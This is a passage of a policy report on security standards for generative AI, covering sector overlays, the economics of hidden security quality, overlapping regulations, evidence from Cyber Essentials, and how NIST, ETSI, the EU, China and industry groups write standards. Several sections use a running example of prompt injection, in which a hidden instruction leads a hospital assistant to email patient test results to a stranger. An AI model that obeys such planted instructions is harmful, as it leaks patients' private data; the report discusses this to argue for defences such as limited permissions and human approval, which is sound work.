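| Bank adds | Board approval of the strategy for technology risk; an agreed division of security duties with cloud providers; special handling of information that could move markets |
| Power utility adds | A person in the loop; continuous monitoring, including for drift; safeguards against the bypassing of safety processes; an assessment of whether the business needs AI for the task |

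The shared base deals mostly with how an attacker gets in and what the system can reach, while the sector overlays deal mostly with the harm that could follow. The two overlap somewhat. Every organisation should limit its assistant's access, for example, but only someone who knows how hospitals work can decide which records an appointments assistant needs.

A shared base can also be too general to be useful. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that generic guidelines and inconsistent terms had confused banks and made it harder for them to defend themselves. If the base only requires organisations to manage their AI risks, each sector has to write the specific requirements itself, and the sectors share very little.

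Industry groups tend to favour building on existing security practices. The Cybersecurity Coalition, a trade group, told NIST in March 2025 that AI is software and that most established ways of securing software apply to it. This is true of logins, updates and logs, but those methods fit prompt injection poorly. MITRE had warned NIST in 2022 that attacks on AI often "fall through the cracks" between existing frameworks. Shared standards therefore need some requirements specific to AI as well as the familiar ones.

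### What buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how bad used cars can drive out good ones when only the sellers know which are which. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, applied the idea to security products in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001).

Suppose half the assistants on sale to hospitals are well secured. Each of these is worth $300,000 a year to a hospital and costs its supplier $260,000 to provide. The others are worth $200,000 and cost $180,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $250,000, which is less than a secure one costs to supply. The careful suppliers leave the market or cut back on security. Hospitals then lower their offers to $200,000 and can buy only insecure assistants, although they would have paid $280,000 for one they could recognise as secure.

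Generative AI fits this model well, because the customer of a hosted service can't confirm which model is answering. But a large bank may be less helpless than the hospital, since it can send in its own testers, demand documents and refuse to sign. A supplier that improves its product to keep the bank's business also improves it for the hospital. If enough large buyers did this, the market might not need a standard.

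Most buyers don't audit their suppliers' security. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), only 28 per cent of medium and large businesses had formally assessed their suppliers' security in the past year. The *UK cyber breaches survey 2026*, from Compare the Cloud, puts the share of UK companies that review the risks from their immediate suppliers at 15 per cent. Private audits are also inefficient, because a bank that audits a supplier has little reason to publish what it learns. The next customer starts from nothing, and a supplier with 500 customers may have to answer 500 questionnaires.

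Even powerful buyers find a shared standard convenient. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the country's largest wealth management companies wanted assurance about more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network. The company asked them to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter level of a government-backed scheme for basic computer security.

Some evidence suggests that buyers use such certificates. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which a consultancy carried out for DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, drew on a survey of 606 current or former certificate holders, of whom 61 per cent said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier and 48 per cent said that a supplier's certificate saved them time on checks. Among 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, 23 per cent preferred certified suppliers. The certificate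 seems to matter more to organisations that have held one, though the survey measured stated preferences rather than actual purchases.

A standard helps buyers judge hidden quality only if someone other than the seller does enough checking to make the label reliable. Anderson pointed out that a supplier who pays for its own evaluation will look for the most lenient evaluator. Cyber Essentials has a milder version of this problem at its basic level, where an organisation assesses itself and an outsider verifies the answers. Only the Plus level includes independent testing of the organisation's systems.

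### Losses that fall on others

A developer decides how much to spend on protecting its model, but its customers bear part of the cost if it spends too little. Consider an invented example. A control costs the developer $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. A breach would cost the developer $10 million and its customers $30 million. The expected benefit of the control is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss:

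Benefit to the developer: (0.10 − 0.04) × $10m = $0.6m a year

Benefit to everyone: (0.10 − 0.04) × ($10m + $30m) = $2.4m a year

The developer declines the control because it costs $1 million and would save the developer an expected $0.6 million, even though it would leave the developer and its customers together $1.4 million a year better off. A careful, well-informed developer could make the same choice. The control would pay for itself only if the developer expected to lose at least about $16.7 million in a breach.

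Anderson gives an example from the early years of cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and it was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less, even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

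Many small customers would struggle to arrange to pay for the control themselves, even though together they would gain $1.8 million a year from it and the developer needs only another $0.4 million to break even. A single large customer might well make that deal. But suppose the developer has 3,000 customers who would each lose $10,000 in a breach. The control is worth $600 a year to each of them, which wouldn't cover an hour or two of a lawyer's time, and each does best if the others pay. They would also struggle to check that the developer was running the control they had paid for. Some of the people at risk, such as those who write to the hospital, can't bargain with the developer at all.

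A standard that required the control would solve this problem if the developer had to follow it. A rule that made the developer liable for an extra $6.7 million of its customers' losses would have the same effect without anyone specifying a control.

The same arithmetic limits what a standard should require. If the control cost $3 million a year, it would cost more than the combined benefit to everyone, and requiring it would be a mistake. Real committees don't know the probabilities this precisely, and one that overestimates the danger will require controls that aren't worth their cost.

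### The cost of overlapping rules

In *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified 117 federal regulations, issued by 37 agencies, that set cybersecurity requirements for private companies. It did not calculate their cost. Eighty of the regulations require companies to report to the government, and these contain at least 125 reporting duties: 48 on incidents, 52 on security plans or other technical information and 25 on audits and reviews. Fifteen of the regulations on incidents apply to financial services, though the number that apply to a particular bank depends on its business. GAO describes the duties as only "potentially" duplicative, since two rules may cover different firms or require different information.

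GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), an earlier letter in the same series, summarises the views of seven industry representatives, each from a different sector. One said that companies in their sector must already report an incident to their regulator within one hour, and that a pending federal rule would require another report within 72 hours. The people trying to stop the attack often have to write these reports as well.

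The closest figure for the burden of duplicated rules comes from the *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), published by the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and based on 86 responses from companies, trade associations and others. A council representing the financial sector reported that many chief information security officers spend 30 to more than 50 per cent of their time on regulatory compliance. The council wants lighter rules, and its figure covers all compliance, including work that improves security and that a sensible bank would do anyway. Some of the work is probably duplicated, but the amount is unknown. If it were a quarter, which is a guess, shared rules would free roughly 8 to 13 per cent of these officers' time.

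To save that time, regulators would have to use the same requirements, which ONCD calls harmonisation, and accept each other's findings that a company has met them, which it calls reciprocity. Without reciprocity, two agencies with an identical rule on logins can still send two sets of auditors. The Cyber Risk Institute's profile condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations into a much shorter set of statements, one of which is that the board has approved the bank's strategy for technology and cybersecurity risk. A bank can save time by assessing itself against each statement once and giving the answer to several regulators.

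A shared AI standard would reduce companies' work only if regulators accepted evidence of meeting it in place of their own checks. If it replaced nothing, American companies would face the standard in addition to 117 sets of federal rules. Regulators also have reasons to keep their own rules: the Securities and Exchange Commission wants investors to learn about cyber risks, while a bank regulator wants the bank to stay open. Recent experience in the US is discouraging. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the forum in which American regulators were supposed to coordinate their cybersecurity rules has been dormant since late 2024.

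GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from November, finds similar fragmentation where AI is concerned. Several experts GAO consulted named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges for defenders who use AI. The first of the assessment's 16 policy options is "Harmonize cybersecurity requirements." This is only modest support for a shared AI security standard, because GAO doesn't recommend any of the options and the assessment focuses more on how attackers and defenders use AI than on how to protect a system like the hospital's assistant.

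### Whether baselines reduce losses

ETSI's AI baseline is too new for anyone to have years of loss records from organisations that follow it. The nearest evidence comes from baselines for ordinary computer systems, above all Cyber Essentials, which covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access control and malware protection.

DSIT cites 2022 insurance data in which organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80 per cent fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the figure at 92 per cent and said the scheme was working.

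Neither figure shows how many claims the scheme prevented, because organisations choose whether to join. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per hundred firms and careless firms make five. If all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified firms will have a claim rate 80 per cent lower even if the certificate has no effect. Selection this extreme is unlikely, but so few organisations are certified that those with certificates could be much more careful than the rest. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1 per cent, held a certificate in early 2024. Certificate holders told DSIT's evaluators that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway.

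Selection can also make Cyber Essentials look less effective than it is in a simple comparison, if many firms join because they are attractive targets. In the UK's longitudinal survey, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident by the first interview were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by the second. Of these organisations, 57 per cent reported another harmful incident at the second interview, while 16 per cent of those that had reported no incident the first time now reported one. The insurance figures alone do not show which bias is larger.

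The wealth manager's network is a better test in one respect, because the firms certified at a large partner's request and not purely on their own initiative. The NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80 per cent. But that figure compares incidents before and after certification, with no similar group of uncertified firms as a control, and the NCSC is promoting the scheme. The certificate probably caused some of the fall, but the figure can't show how much.

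Evidence from simulations is weaker. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, discusses an earlier experiment in which researchers imagined four firms and picked 200 known software flaws at random. Cyber Essentials wholly or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of the 137 flaws that affected the firms. But the researchers assumed that firms install updates promptly, which they often don't. Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, and only about 5 per cent of known flaws are ever exploited.

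The review's findings on multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password to log in, challenge standards more seriously than the selection problem does. In studies of individual accounts, it cut the risk of compromise by as much as 99 per cent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. One likely reason is that organisations apply it inconsistently. The reviewers conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk.

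That conclusion is a strong argument against checklists but a weaker one against standards that test how a control works. "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" is a poor requirement because a firm can answer yes while leaving half its accounts unprotected. A better requirement would have an auditor try to open patient records with only a password. The review also includes a survey of firms in Israel, in which having six easy controls was associated with a fall in the share of firms reporting an attack from 80 to 42 per cent. The answers are self-reported and the link may not be causal, but they suggest a basic set of controls can be worth having.

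The strongest predictor of trouble in the review was an organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach. In Marsh's data, firms that hardened their systems, for example by switching off what they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. For the next-best control, the figure was 2.92. These are correlations too, but the mechanism is obvious and also applies to AI. If staff must approve every email the hospital's assistant sends, a hidden instruction can't make it send test results to a stranger on its own.

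The second-best predictor, how quickly organisations install security updates, applies only partly to generative AI. The hospital can update the software around the model, but no supplier has an update that ends prompt injection. Ordinary baselines will still stop some attackers who use AI. GAO describes a February 2026 case in which an unskilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly got into devices with stolen credentials because the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

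### The case against standardising now

There is good reason not to standardise a security score for generative AI models yet. GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, and its experts complained of frameworks that are already outdated. If testers can't agree on how to measure resistance to prompt injection, any pass mark would be a guess. These problems are a much weaker reason to delay requiring logs, limited permissions and checks on downloaded files. Security teams have understood these controls for decades, and hospitals and banks need them for the assistants they run today.

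USTelecom, a trade association, told ONCD that static rules risk "locking in place outdated practices". For example, a rule that firms must fix every software flaw within a set number of days would make them spend time on the 95 per cent of flaws that nobody exploits. The US government instead supported public catalogues of flaws, including one of flaws that attackers are known to be using. An AI standard could similarly require operators to test against current attacks and leave the list of attacks to a document that changes more often, such as ATLAS.

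Looser requirements last longer, but an outsider can prove less with them. Verizon praised NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to ONCD for not prescribing practices that may soon be out of date, but admitted that using it doesn't ensure any particular level of security. Standards bodies can reduce this conflict by revising their standards often, but companies then have to keep adapting.

A shared standard could also make everyone fail in the same way. If it required every organisation to install the same filter for hidden instructions, an attacker who got past the filter at a hospital would also get past it at a bank or a utility. In conventional security, one insurer found that organisations with exposed devices from Fortinet, which supplies virtual private networks (VPNs), were three times as likely to make a claim. A baseline that required "a VPN" would not have helped organisations avoid those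 devices, and one that named a popular brand might have spread the problem. A standard can reduce this risk by specifying results and leaving the choice of product open. Some common failure will remain under any standard, because so many organisations use the same models.

Finally, large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. If meeting a standard costs every company $200,000, a start-up with sales of $2 million spends 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with sales of $10 billion spends 0.002 per cent. Industry representatives told GAO that small organisations generally face the same rules as large ones but lack the staff to handle them. Google and other large developers could therefore gain from strict standards even if their reasons for wanting them are sincere.

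The National Defense Industry Association also told ONCD that inconsistent rules are a barrier to entry for small and mid-sized firms, which can't afford to comply with several schemes at once. One recognised certificate could let a small supplier reassure a bank that has never heard of it, and 69 per cent of the certificate holders in DSIT's survey believed Cyber Essentials had made them more competitive. Whether a shared standard favours incumbents depends largely on the cost of proving compliance. Cyber Essentials keeps its basic level affordable by relying on self-assessment, which also makes a certificate at that level weaker evidence of compliance.

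## Who writes the standards: government and industry

Who writes a shared standard also affects whether it favours large companies. A company that builds models knows how attackers defeat them, but it has to pay to meet the standard. A government agency has no product to protect, but it usually knows less about the models.

Existing documents on AI security are produced in four ways. Companies can write guidance together. An agency can publish drafts and ask companies to comment. A government can write a text and take it to a standards body. Lawmakers can set a goal and leave standards bodies to work out the details.

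### Companies write their own guidance

Google published SAIF on its own in June 2023 and spent much of the following year recruiting other companies. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced the resulting Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) on 18 July 2024 in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. They called SAIF "just the first step" and said that companies need a forum where they can work together to put any industry framework into practice. OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes technical standards and open-source software, hosts the coalition.

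Thirteen other organizations joined Google as founders, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Most of the founders sell models, chips, cloud computing or security products. PayPal is the clearest exception, and none of the founders is a hospital, power utility or consumer group.

CoSAI began with three workstreams. One deals with the supply chain and builds on SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was made. Such a record, called provenance, would give the hospital more information than a hash, because it shows which data and software the supplier used to make the file. Another helps security teams decide which defences to invest in as attackers start to use AI. For the third, on governance, CoSAI promised a list of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard that companies could use to assess their own products.

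The coalition later added a workstream on agents, which in July 2025 published principles for designing them securely. Other papers cover signing model files, responding to incidents and securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. In October 2025 Google also gave CoSAI the data behind SAIF's map of risks. This material is useful, and CoSAI produced much of it within 18 months. But it is guidance rather than a standard, and a company that filled in the scorecard would be assessing itself.

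A newer group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, introduced its SAFE guidelines at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes an attempt to do for AI defence what open-source software did for cloud computing, with tools for securing agents that anyone can inspect. That would help the hospital, which could have an expert read a filter's code before relying on it. But NVIDIA, a founder of CoSAI, is also prominent in the alliance, and two sets of voluntary guidance from overlapping groups of companies do little to reduce the duplication that banks already complain about.

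### NIST drafts and companies comment

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to extend its Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI within 270 days. NIST published a draft in April 2024 and the final version, SP 800-218A, on 26 July, the day of the deadline. It adds practices that ordinary software doesn't need, such as checking training data for signs of poisoning before using it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the document. It covers how companies develop models and build them into software, but offers little to organizations that already have an AI assistant running, such as a hospital.

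The Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, has taken much longer. In May 2025, *NIST Working on New Framework to Address AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* (Smith, 2025) reported a forecast that it could be out within six months. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December. Of the nine people who wrote it (Megas et al.), seven worked for MITRE, a non-profit, at the time, so NIST got much of its expertise from outside government, but not from a company selling AI.

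The preliminary draft drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April meeting, sets out its proposed responses. The draft had given each security outcome a priority of 1, 2 or 3. Commenters found the scheme unclear, and some asked for a fourth level. NIST preferred to drop priorities altogether, arguing that they differ between sectors, could clash with those in other profiles and would soon be out of date. A low ranking might also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs. These are good reasons, but without priorities a hospital with two security staff gets no advice on which outcomes in a long list to tackle first.

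The draft also used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever it identified nothing specific to AI. Commenters objected that the phrase was ambiguous and could hide real differences. One suggestion was to agree minimum standards for things such as agents' privileges, records of system activity and tests of recovery after an attack. NIST offered several new wordings and preferred one stating that no AI-specific considerations were identified and that the organisation's existing security programme is sufficient. It passed over a version reminding organisations to protect an AI system's "output and action channels", which are where a hidden instruction does its damage at the hospital.

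On both points, NIST moved away from anything an outsider could check. That suits a document meant for every kind of organisation. NIST never intended the profile to be a standard, but others may treat it as one. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) suggests it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

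The profile is still unfinished. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) lists a full public draft, another workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. In May 2026 a NIST manager, Victoria Pillitteri, expected the next release "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). By August NIST had published only a summary of its January workshop, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026). One theme in the summary was how to keep the profile stable over time. In mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

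### Where the overlays stand

The overlays matter more to an auditor because they start from SP 800-53, a catalogue of actual controls. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025, followed in January 2026 by an outline of the first overlay and a timetable for the series. NIST (2026) planned an introductory volume and four overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents, in that order. Drafts of the introduction and the predictive AI overlay were due by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

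By May the dates had slipped. Washington Technology reported that Pillitteri now expected the draft on predictive AI in the summer and the one on agents in late summer or early autumn. That would put agents well ahead of their place in the January plan, probably because so many companies are deploying them. She still aimed to finish in 2027. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST could meet the 2027 target, but it would have to draft, revise and complete most of the series in little more than a year.

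The outline also gives some idea of what an overlay will add. It assumes that an organisation already meets NIST's baseline for systems of moderate impact, then adapts selected controls to AI. For least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, NIST adds that the organisation should work out the minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for people. The outline's summary table lists eleven sample controls. NIST proposes new explanatory text for all of them and a recommended setting for one, but changes none of the requirements. The sample is small and concerns predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. But if the generative overlay follows the same pattern, the hospital will get better explanations of controls it already has and few new controls.

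### New names and more drafts

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal departments to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's "generative SI" is the same technology as generative AI, but NIST has not changed its older publications, so one project can appear under two names. "SI" also has an earlier meaning in SP 800-53, where it marks the controls for system and information integrity, including SI-10, which covers checking inputs.

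The centre that tests advanced models for the US government has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* records that Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported the same mission for CAISI in 2025, so CAISSI is CAISI under a new name. It is still part of NIST and the Commerce Department.

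In February 2026, before the second renaming, the centre launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. The initiative supports industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. Identity is a practical problem for the hospital because, if its assistant logs in with a nurse's account, the records system can't show which of them opened a file. In January, NIST had asked the public about threats to agents, and in February it published a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions. These documents gather ideas for standards and don't set requirements yet.

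NIST has since opened several more consultations. Comments on its draft taxonomy of attacks on agents close on 18 December 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 people, after which NIST listed updating its incident response guidelines as future work. On 9 December NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which will replace its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The announcement's illustration shows the original framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

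Anyone may comment on these drafts, but few organisations can keep up with them all. Google can assign staff to every consultation, but a hospital probably can't and may have to rely on a trade association to speak for it.

### Britain writes a text and ETSI adopts it

In November 2023, Britain's NCSC and the American agency CISA published guidelines for secure AI system development, backed by agencies from 18 countries, including their own. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. They are advice, written largely for the companies that build these systems.

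The British government then set out to turn the advice into a standard. In May 2024 DSIT published a draft code of practice with 12 principles and asked for views. After the consultation it added a 13th, on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life, and published the final code on 31 January 2025. DSIT had planned from the start to offer the text to a standards body.

ETSI published its version, the technical specification TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the code. The members of an ETSI committee can approve a technical specification themselves. A European standard also has to go to national standards organisations for comment and a vote, and that stage lasted until December, when ETSI adopted EN 304 223. Going from draft code to European standard took about 19 months. NIST took roughly as long to get its profile from a first workshop to a review of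 comments on a preliminary draft.

ETSI could move fast because the British government had already drafted a code and consulted publicly on it. Companies gave their views in that consultation and again at ETSI, which they can join directly, but they were amending a government's text. That probably helps explain why ETSI kept the code's structure of 13 principles. Reaching agreement left parts of the standard vague, such as the requirement for "proportionate" protection of model weights.

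National standards organisations across Europe adopt a European standard as their own and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. This gives EN 304 223 a wider reach than a British code could have had, though companies don't have to follow it.

### The EU sets a goal in law

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave or perform. The Act names data poisoning and manipulated inputs among the threats but leaves the methods for testing to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

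The European Commission begins the process of making a harmonised standard by sending a formal request to the European standards bodies. A technical committee, made up largely of experts nominated by national standards bodies, writes a draft. The national bodies collect public comments and vote, usually twice. The Commission then checks the text against the law and can refuse to cite a standard that falls short.

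In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including cybersecurity. The bodies' joint committee missed the deadline, partly because it began work before lawmakers had agreed the Act's final wording. Another reason is that the existing international standards it might have borrowed mostly concern how an organisation manages its own risks, whereas the Act protects the people a product might harm. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was on quality management. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was not yet ready.

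That same month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a standard skip its second vote if the first went well, aiming to have the main texts available by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the law's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards that companies were waiting for as technical advice were late.

EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it is not harmonised under the AI Act, so a product that meets every provision is not presumed to comply with the Act. A company selling a high-risk system to hospitals may eventually have to compare two European standards on AI security, written by different bodies and with different legal effects.

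China also uses a standard to spell out the details of a law, but its regulator keeps much closer control of the process. Its interim rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. By October, TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, had drafted detailed requirements, which it issued as a technical document in February 2024. A revised version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025 and took effect that November. Chinese companies take part in TC260's work, but the internet regulator that oversees generative AI services also guides the committee.

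GB/T 45654-2025 sets pass marks, which ETSI's standard does not. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. An outsider could easily show that a company had missed one of these figures. However, the provider compiles the questions itself. Most of them test for forbidden or harmful content, including political content, rather than resistance to an attacker, so a hospital's assistant could score 99 per cent and still email a patient's results to a stranger.

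### Comparing the four

| | Companies write | NIST drafts, companies comment | Britain writes, ETSI adopts | EU law and harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on models and cloud services, weak on the sectors that use them | Strong, with help from MITRE and a large pool of commenters | Good; security agencies began it and companies revised it | Broad, but spread across national delegations |
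| Speed | First papers within about a year | Nine months with a deadline, well over a year without one | About 19 months from draft code to European standard | No finished standard two and a half years after the request |
| Openness | Papers are free, but members choose the subjects | Anyone can read and comment on drafts | Public consultation, then work among ETSI's members; the text is free | Comments go through national bodies; texts are usually for sale |
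| Independence from the firms affected | Low | Moderate, but exposed to changes of government | Fairly high at the start, lower at ETSI | Moderate; the Commission checks work in which companies take a large part |
| Reach | Whoever chooses to follow | Mostly American organisations, by habit and contract | Europe and beyond, but voluntary | The whole EU market, with legal effect |

The speeds are not strictly comparable, because a companion to an existing framework is easier to write than a new standard. Still, NIST produced SP 800-218A in nine months under a presidential order and has spent far longer on documents without one. A deadline isn't enough by itself, as CEN and CENELEC showed. It seems to work best when one organisation writes the document and doesn't need dozens of others to agree.

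Independence is harder to judge from a list of authors. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. It also said that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre six months earlier. Washington Technology noted that in May the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit models for testing, reportedly because of sensitivities in the White House. These reports show that an agency can be independent of industry and still depend on politicians whose priorities may change before a standard is finished. They do not show that a company influenced a NIST document.

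### Who should lead

One argument for industry leadership is that developers see attacks on their own models first and know which defences would make a product too slow or expensive to use. Adkins and Venables argue that AI needs security standards that can keep up with its growth, and that companies have to work together to apply them. Pillitteri, though she works for a government agency, accepts part of this. Washington Technology reported her saying that NIST's standards can't keep pace with a technology like AI, and that its guidance should offer a basic playbook for suppliers to build on.

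American policy also favours letting industry lead. Commerce called the reformed CAISI "pro-innovation", and SSTI lists helping industry develop voluntary standards among CAISI's tasks. Companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, and engineers are more likely to be able to implement them.

The main case against industry leadership is that companies have a reason to leave out expensive requirements, especially where customers would bear most of the loss. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a similar complaint in *Bias baked in* (2025). It found that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee writing the AI Act's standards came from companies or consultancies. A headcount doesn't prove that companies weakened any particular clause, and the work requires people who understand AI systems, most of whom work for companies.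 But the figure does show that industry can still have a large role in writing the standards when a standards body is in charge.

None of the groups of documents that Zhou and colleagues compared requires a provider to let customers verify which model answered them or whether their bill was right. Providers would have to pay for that proof, and it might embarrass them, so an industry group has little incentive to demand it. But the documents include NIST's and the EU's AI Act, so governments left out this requirement too. Perhaps nobody in industry or government thought of it, or customers had too little influence on either.

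Industry can write strict rules when the companies writing them are harmed by other people's carelessness. The big payment card companies wrote such rules for the shops and processors that handle card numbers, because stolen numbers cost the card system money. CoSAI's members, by contrast, would mostly be writing requirements for themselves, while hospitals, banks and patients bore much of the loss. Insurers or large groups of buyers have incentives closer to those of the card companies, but neither has led the work on AI.

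Governments can lead on standards only if they have people able to do the work. A government that can't test a model has to take the developer's word for what is feasible. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that current government capacity is insufficient for the most extreme risks from advanced AI. It proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points to a related weakness: CISA, which co-wrote the 2023 guidelines with Britain, has no visible part in the new federal task force on AI security.

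On present evidence, the British approach is the best of the four for basic requirements such as logs, limited permissions and checks on files. These controls are well understood, so a government can require them of everyone without a developer's inside knowledge. Industry groups are better placed to write the parts that change quickly, such as how to test an agent against the latest attacks. Companies should also have a say in the basic requirements, because they can spot ones that won't work, but someone who doesn't have to pay for meeting them should make the final decision. Hospitals and other buyers need enough money and staff to take part.

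## What makes companies follow a standard

EN 304 223, SAIF and almost everything NIST publishes are voluntary. Following a standard costs money, so a company needs a reason to do it, and there are five main ones. The company may have promised the public that it would. It may want a certificate to show customers. A large buyer may refuse to sign a contract unless the company follows the standard. A court or an insurer may make the company pay for a breach. Or a law may require the company to follow the standard.

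### Public promises

A promise works through reputation. If a developer announces that it will protect its model weights, journalists, customers and its own staff can complain if they find out that it hasn't.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies using their own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

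The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. Scores for protecting unreleased weights were much lower. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three. The average was 17 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the scores of the individual companies work out at 17.)

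A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still protect its weights well. Security teams have good reasons to keep details private, and the companies had not promised to publish them. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop models. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something without helping thieves.

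High scores don't show that the commitments worked either. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies, perhaps because the members already did much of what they promised. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often too vague to break and didn't make anyone responsible for checking them.

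After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies made more detailed promises by publishing safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, including model theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The comparison may be harsh, because aviation has had decades to develop its practices, but a company could have scored 54 per cent by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion.

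Vague wording was a large part of the problem. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores reflect the commitments in the documents rather than what companies do, so a company with strong security and a vague document would score badly.

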